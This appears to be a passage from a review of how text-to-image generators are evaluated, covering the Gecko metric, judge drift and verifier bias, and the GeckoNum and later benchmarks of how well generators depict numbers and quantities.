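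The Gecko metric depends on models built by other companies or teams. Nematzadeh and her colleagues see this as a strength, because the metric improves when someone installs a better model. Switching from PaLM-2 and PaLI to Gemini Flash raised its side-by-side accuracy on Gecko(R) by about 10 points. But scores from two versions of the metric aren't comparable, and someone has to keep updating it.

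### How judges fall behind newer generators

*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses GenEval, a popular 2023 benchmark, to show what can happen when nobody updates a benchmark's scoring method. GenEval has 553 short prompts about objects, colours, counts and positions. It scores images with CLIP and an object detector, a program that finds and labels objects. When GenEval was released, its scores matched human judgment on 83% of images.

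The team collected more than 23,000 human judgments of images from eight generators. For the two oldest generators, GenEval's score was within about 3 points of the human score. For the newest, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, GenEval's score was 75.4% and the human score was 93.1%, a gap of 17.7 points. As a result, GenEval ranked this generator behind two others, Qwen-Image and Bagel, although people ranked it first.

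Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift, meaning that generators start to produce kinds of images that a fixed judge evaluates poorly. The results of *EPIC* (2026), a study of a method for making generators follow complex prompts, are consistent with this. GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 images that GenEval had marked as failures and judged that 190 of them met the requirements. GPT-5.5 can also make mistakes, so the human study is stronger evidence.

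VQA models can also become less reliable for scoring images as new generators appear. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore with three versions of the Qwen VQA model, released between August 2024 and September 2025. Each version's scores agreed well with human judgments for generators older than that version, and less well for newer ones.

They found a smaller decline with their own metric, Soft-TIFA, which closely resembles Gecko. A VQA model answers one question about each object, attribute or relation in the prompt, and the metric averages the probabilities of the correct answers. Unlike Gecko's questions, these come from the same templates as the prompts, so none are invented and no part of a prompt is skipped. They suggest that smaller questions make a VQA model less sensitive to changes in the images, but warn that Soft-TIFA might drift over a longer period. This is encouraging for Gecko's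 design, although they didn't test the Gecko metric.

Soft-TIFA also has a version that uses the geometric mean, which one low probability pulls down more than it does a simple average. Suppose an image has ten questions, and the correct answers have a probability of 0.95 on nine of them and 0.05 on the tenth. The simple average is a high 0.86, even though the image almost certainly fails the prompt. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten probabilities, is about 0.71.

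Kamath and colleagues compared the metrics by how often a correct image scored above a faulty one. On their prompts, this figure was 94.5% for the geometric version, 93.0% for the ordinary average, 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. The Gecko metric's ordinary average is therefore somewhat less reliable than the geometric version when every detail needs to be right.

### Errors that differ between generators

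*Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) challenges the argument that a judge's bias cancels out. The researchers examined 6,240 images generated by Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2-dev. The prompts asked for a certain number of objects, such as chairs, or parts, such as the drawers of a dresser. The researchers recorded whether each image was clear enough for counting and showed the right number.

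They then tested verifiers, the models that turn images into benchmark scores, on a balanced subset of 2,280 images. They ran each of five open models with four sets of instructions, for 20 setups in total. Some setups let the model reject an unclear image, and some gave it worked examples.

For each generator, the bias *b* is the verifier's score minus the human score. The distortion of a comparison is then

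D = b(first generator) − b(second generator)

If a verifier overrates both generators by 5 points, D is 0 and the comparison is unaffected. But people scored Qwen-Image-2512 25.4 points above FLUX.2-dev, and all 20 setups shrank that gap, by 7.5 to 25 points. A setup can be accurate overall and still badly distort the comparison. One came within 3 points of the human score for the two generators combined but put them only 0.4 points apart.

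The effect changed a ranking when Li and colleagues added a third generator, Z-Image. People scored Z-Image at 71.3% and FLUX.2-dev at 66.6%, but all four setups the team tested ranked FLUX.2-dev higher. The setups scored Z-Image within 2.6 points of the human score but overrated FLUX.2-dev by 5.4 to 11.2 points.

This reversal is less certain than the shrinking gap. All four setups used the same small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and only one person labelled the Z-Image pictures. Traffic lights also had a large influence, because FLUX.2-dev often drew several sets of lights on one pole, which people rejected and verifiers tended to accept. Leaving out the traffic lights changed both the human and the automatic order. Li and colleagues also estimate that the human order might not hold on a wider range of prompts.

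In another test, more relevant to question-based metrics, they asked a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, separate yes-or-no questions about whether an image contained exactly two objects, exactly three, and so on. It answered 97.1% of the questions correctly, but accepted the right count and rejected all others for only 90.4% of images. A question-based metric can therefore misjudge about one image in ten even when nearly all its answers are correct.

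Li and colleagues studied only counting and did not run the Gecko metric, so their figures don't measure its errors. But they did find that a verifier's bias can differ between generators, so equal bias shouldn't be assumed without checking.

### Use in Google Cloud

Google Cloud sells a similar kind of evaluation. Sigler and Nardini (2025), in *How good is your AI?*, describe a service that writes separate criteria for each item and then has a model judge the item against them. They say Google Cloud worked with its research team on a version for generated images and video. Their post doesn't name Gecko, but Google offers this version under that name.

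Wiles and colleagues had already tried the metric on video, where it predicted 55.8% of side-by-side choices, compared with 52.0% for VQAScore. That is a modest result for picking the better of two clips automatically.

Sigler and Nardini give no accuracy figures for the commercial service. They recommend that customers compare its results with their own human-rated examples. Given what Li and colleagues found, those examples should include images from every generator the customer wants to compare. Customers can also review and edit the criteria.

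## Controlled tests: can image generators depict numbers and quantities?

Counting suits a controlled test because people can usually check the answer. But older prompt sets tend to mix counting with other demands. Kajić and colleagues give the example "Two zebras in Cape Town", which also requires a generator to depict Cape Town. If the picture is wrong, it's hard to tell which part of the prompt caused the error.

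For GeckoNum, the researchers filled 12 templates with different numbers and nouns, changing one thing at a time, to compare prompts such as "3 cats", "three cats", "three red cats" and "There are three cats above one manatee." If a generator gets the first prompt right and the last one wrong, it can evidently draw three cats, so the problem must lie in what the longer prompt adds.

### What the tests borrow from research on children

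The team's definition of numerical reasoning draws on the psychologists Gelman and Gallistel's abstraction principle. Someone who grasps a number can apply it to any set, so "two" means the same quantity for two apples as for two letters. The researchers therefore varied the nouns and sentences around each number.

Two harder parts of the benchmark also come from research with children. Children learn the concept of zero late and with difficulty, so some prompts ask for none of something. When Shipley and Shepperson showed three- and four-year-olds a fork broken in two, the children counted each piece as a fork, so one GeckoNum prompt asks for a table with two forks, one of them snapped in half.

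The closest earlier study is *Can Generative Multimodal Models Count to Ten?*, by Rane, Ku and colleagues, including Nematzadeh's former postdoctoral supervisor, Tom Griffiths. They adapted a standard test in which a child has to give a puppet a certain number of objects, such as five toy lemons. Most children can reliably give one by the age of two and a half or three. They learn two some months later, then three and perhaps four. After that they learn the rest quickly, having realised that each number is one more than the last.

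The group prompted three sizes of the image generator Parti to draw 1 to 15 familiar foods or animals. The largest was fairly reliable up to four but did poorly at seven and above, with no sign of the jump in ability that children make. Unusual descriptions also made the counts less accurate. For the middle-sized Parti, the correlation between requested and drawn counts was 0.78 on prompts like "six red apples" but 0.49 on ones like "six spotted apples".

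### Three tasks and how people rated them

| Task | Prompts | Example | What raters did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact numbers | 1,260 | "3 durians and three bonsais." | Typed a count for each kind of object |
| Approximate quantities and zero | 69 | "An image of a shelf. There are many books on the shelf." | Picked the line that best described the image |
| Parts and fractions | 57 | "A pizza cut into 3 slices." | Answered yes-or-no questions written by the DSG method |

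The raters never saw the prompt, so the requested number couldn't influence their answers. Twenty-five people took part, and five rated each image. For exact numbers, the most common of the five answers became the image's count. If raters typed 3, 3, 3, 4 and 2, the count was 3. The generator got credit only if the count matched the number in the prompt exactly.

Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.86 and 0.90 on the three tasks, higher than for any of the rating forms in the Gecko study. The remaining disagreements were often about what an object is. Raters counted eggs in their shells but frequently left out fried ones, and some explained that they saw a fried egg as a dish.

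The study covered 12 generators, each of which generated five images per prompt, or 83,160 images in total. The public release has 52,721 images and 479,570 human annotations, so it presumably contains only part of the material.

### What went wrong in 2024

The table shows percentage scores for the model that did best at exact counting in each of the five generator families. Newer generators have since outperformed all of these models.

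| Generator | Exact numbers | Approximate quantities and zero | Parts and fractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 45.2 | 48.7 | 48.8 |
| Midjourney v6 | 42.5 | 35.0 | 48.9 |
| SD3 | 40.0 | 33.9 | 47.8 |
| Muse-B | 39.8 | 24.6 | 46.2 |
| Imagen-C | 34.9 | 27.0 | 50.6 |
| Chance | 10.0 | 24.6 | 50.0 |

Even DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image generator at the time, became less accurate with each added object. On the simplest prompts, such as "7 kangaroos", it drew the right number 94% of the time when asked for one object, 76% for two, 67% for three and 44% for four. When asked for ten, it drew more than ten in 84% of images.

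Changes in wording that kept the quantity the same also affected accuracy. For numbers from one to four, 10 of the 12 generators did significantly better with number words than with digits. SD3 was right 70.0% of the time with words and 50.6% with digits. Nine generators did better with common nouns than with rare ones, but this comparison used only 40 nouns, which may differ in ways other than frequency. For example, Imagen models were especially likely to draw several objects when asked for one pistachio, olive or cookie, perhaps because photographs rarely show just one.

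Adding a second kind of object usually lowered accuracy more than adding a colour, which caused a significant drop for only three generators. The next table, from Kajić and colleagues, gives percentages for numbers from one to four and a smaller set of nouns.

| Prompt | DALL·E 3 | Midjourney v6 | Muse-B | SD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of object | 76 | 83 | 73 | 82 |
| Two kinds | 48 | 44 | 67 | 42 |
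| Two kinds in a spatial relation | 40 | 33 | 42 | 28 |

The spatial relation significantly lowered accuracy for every generator except DALL·E 3. The ranking of the generators also changes, with Midjourney ahead on the first row and Muse-B on the second, although DALL·E 3 has the best average over all the exact-number prompts. A single counting score can therefore hide the same kind of reversal that Wiles and colleagues found between their prompt sets.

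On approximate quantities, 11 of the 12 generators did best on "many", and all 12 did worst on "no". DALL·E 3 consistently failed to draw a watermelon with no seeds or a cake with no candles. Such images are also unusual, so these prompts may partly test whether a generator can depart from the typical picture, as well as whether it can depict zero. The sample is also small, with only 24 prompts covering "no", "a few" and "many" together.

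The results on fractions are the least informative. For some prompts, the DSG method produced only two relevant questions, one as trivial as "Are there apples?" A generator could therefore score 50% on such a prompt, the same as chance, by drawing whole apples and ignoring the fraction.

The questions could also penalise a correct picture. One prompt asked for a pencil with one half red and the other half blue. All five raters agreed that one image had the right colours but answered no to "Is there half of a pencil?" and "Is the pencil in two halves?", so the image got three marks out of five. Kajić and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The results suggest that generators handled fractions badly, but they can't show how badly.

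### Can automatic metrics spot a wrong count?

Kajić and colleagues tested five metrics on the simplest prompts, with numbers from one to four. For each of five generators, they split the images into correct and incorrect, then checked whether each metric tended to score the correct ones higher. Gecko, DSG and VNLI passed this test for all five generators, TIFA for four and CLIPScore for one.

Most generators supplied about 1,600 images, so a metric could pass this test even if it gave many wrong images high scores. Ranking the generators was harder. VNLI ordered eight of the ten possible pairs correctly, Gecko ordered seven, and the other metrics did worse.

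The questions for these prompts are simple, so the result depends mostly on whether the VQA model can count. PaLIGemma, an open VQA model, matched the raters' count on 68.4% of questions about GeckoNum images. The researchers then trained it to count, using either real images alone or an equally large set that was half Imagen images. On images from Muse-B, the version trained on real images alone was right 70.3% of the time, and the version trained on the mixed set was right 89.4% of the time. Models trained to count only in real images may therefore count poorly in generated ones, but adding generated images to the training set seems to fix this.

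### Do generators have a concept of number?

Kajić and colleagues conclude that the generators "do not form abstract representations of numbers". Their results fit this conclusion. A generator that represented three as a quantity should be about as accurate whether the prompt says "3" or "three", and whether the objects are dogs or axolotls.

But a generator might encode the number correctly and still produce the wrong count when composing the image. DALL·E 3 is also an awkward case because neither digits nor rare nouns significantly affected its accuracy, yet it still failed on most requests for four objects.

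In *Same Layout, Different Count*, Yue and Vance (2026) looked inside a later generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. It starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by text conditioning, the form in which the prompt reaches the image-making part of the model. The same noise and prompt always produce the same image, so the researchers could change only the number and see the effect.

They first trained a simple statistical model to predict numbers from part of the text conditioning. It correctly ordered large number words left out of its training relative to other numbers in 89% of pairs, compared with 98% for small ones, so that part of the conditioning contained some information about the size of large numbers. But for requests between 12 and 30, asking for more objects produced more in only about half of the pairs whose counts differed, as one would expect if the number had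 no effect.

The researchers tried amplifying the number word and training the model on images with known counts, but large numbers still had no clear effect. Putting a noisy grid of objects into the starting noise worked better. People found the requested count in 59% of those images, compared with 4% with the prompt alone. So the model can draw the right number of objects even when that number is large, but the number word doesn't make it do so.

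The claim that image generators have "no abstract representation" of number is probably too strong if it means that the number is nowhere in the model. The weaker claim, that generators can't reliably depict an arbitrary number of objects, holds up well. The probe's ability to read numbers in order doesn't prove that the model has an abstract concept of number, and the probe covered only one model, which GeckoNum did not include.

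For small numbers, the number requested clearly has some effect on how many objects appear in the image. When Yue and Vance compared requests for two to eight objects in five open generators, the larger request produced more objects in 80% to 99% of the pairs whose counts differed.

They call this share the order. Suppose a model starts from the same noise and draws 9 chairs when asked for twelve and 14 when asked for twenty. Both pictures are wrong, but the pair counts as correctly ordered. For numbers above ten, this measure shows whether a model draws more objects when asked for more, which an exact-match score like GeckoNum's can miss.

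| Generator | Order, requests for 12 to 25 | Exactly right, requests for 12 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.47 | 0% |
| SD3.5 Medium | 0.57 | 4% |
| SDXL | 0.65 | 3% |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | 0.73 | 13% |
| Qwen-Image | 0.78 | 21% |
| Simulated loose estimator | 0.72 to 0.80 | 5–7% |

The last row is a simulated generator that aims for the requested number but often misses it by a wide margin. It is exactly right about as rarely as SD3.5 Medium, which hardly follows the number at all, but the order distinguishes the two. Small differences between the real generators mean little because people counted only 16 kinds of object per generator.

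Kajić and colleagues also suspected that more training data might not be enough to fix counting. Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (2025) by training three generators on up to 500,000 artificial images, each with a known count between 1 and 50. None drew the exact number more than 23% of the time, and larger models and datasets did not consistently improve the results. This only partly supports the suspicion, because the team adjusted just a small share of each model's weights. Training a generator from scratch on better data might work better.

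### Where counting stands now

Generators have improved a good deal since the first GeckoNum results. Later in 2024, Google reported that Imagen 3 scored 58.6% on the exact-number task, 12 percentage points higher than DALL·E 3. Several of GeckoNum's authors, including Nematzadeh, contributed to the Imagen 3 report, so the test was not independent, though raters again counted the objects. Imagen 3 was still 51.6 percentage points less accurate when asked for five objects than when asked for one.

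In October 2025, Zhao and colleagues published results for GPT-4o, whose image generator OpenAI had released that March. They used only GeckoNum's simplest prompts, on which GPT-4o averaged 71.1% across the numbers from one to ten. This average isn't comparable to DALL·E 3's 45.2%, which includes harder prompts. Comparing the results for individual numbers is fairer, since both models' results come from the simplest prompts and human counts.

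| Number requested | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 100% |
| 2 | 76% | 100% |
| 3 | 67% | 100% |
| 4 | 44% | 92.5% |
| 5 | 27% | 71.3% |

GPT-4o's accuracy then fell to between 55% and 65% for six to nine objects, and to 12.5% for ten. Both GPT-4o and FLUX.1 [pro] did better on nine objects than on eight, with FLUX.1 [pro] rising from 20% to 52.5%. Rane and colleagues had seen a similar rise with Parti, which often arranged nine objects in a three-by-three grid. The newer generators may be doing the same, in which case some of their success comes from a familiar layout rather than from counting.

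Image generators still struggle with larger numbers. In *NumBench*, Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026) used prompts for 1 to 100 objects and scored each image by the difference between the number of objects shown and the number requested, as a proportion of the number requested, with a perfect image scoring 1. None of the commercial generators for which they plot results reached 0.75 on single-category prompts for 1 to 25 objects, and none exceeded 0.16 for 76 to 100.

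NumBench came out in August 2026, but its OpenAI images date from January and February 2025, when ChatGPT still used DALL·E 3. They don't show how well OpenAI's current generator performs. Half of the prompts also specify features such as "merged", "cropped" or "blurry", which can make the right count unclear. Above 50 objects, the human raters often disagreed, and Wadhwa and colleagues treat those results only as a stress test.

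Scoring by relative error can also rank a generator that ignores the requested number above one that follows it. Yue and Vance calculated that, for requests above ten in their study, a generator that always drew sixteen objects would have an average error of 27%, while their looser simulated estimator, which does follow the request, would have an error of 38%.

The newest figures for OpenAI's and Google's generators come from *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026), a benchmark of deliberately difficult prompts. Its "quantity and precision" category includes large numbers of objects, exact ratios, angles and readings on instruments. Under strict scoring, which requires an image to meet every hard requirement, Google's Nano Banana Pro got 17.1% and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 got 13.2%.

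Generators with these low scores may still be able to handle a simple prompt like "four cats". GPT-Image-1, the developer version of GPT-4o's image generator, scored 2.7% in the same category, even though GPT-4o had drawn one, two and three objects without a mistake on GeckoNum's simplest prompts. By that comparison, OpenAI's generators have improved, but GenOlympiad has no separate score for simple counting.

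GPT-6 Astra, a language model, did much better, with 40.8%. It wrote a program to draw each picture instead of generating the image directly. A program can repeat an instruction exactly 35 times, which probably helps with large counts, though the category also covers angles and ratios. Across the benchmark, an AI judge rated the appearance of its pictures 4.61 out of 10, compared with 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5.
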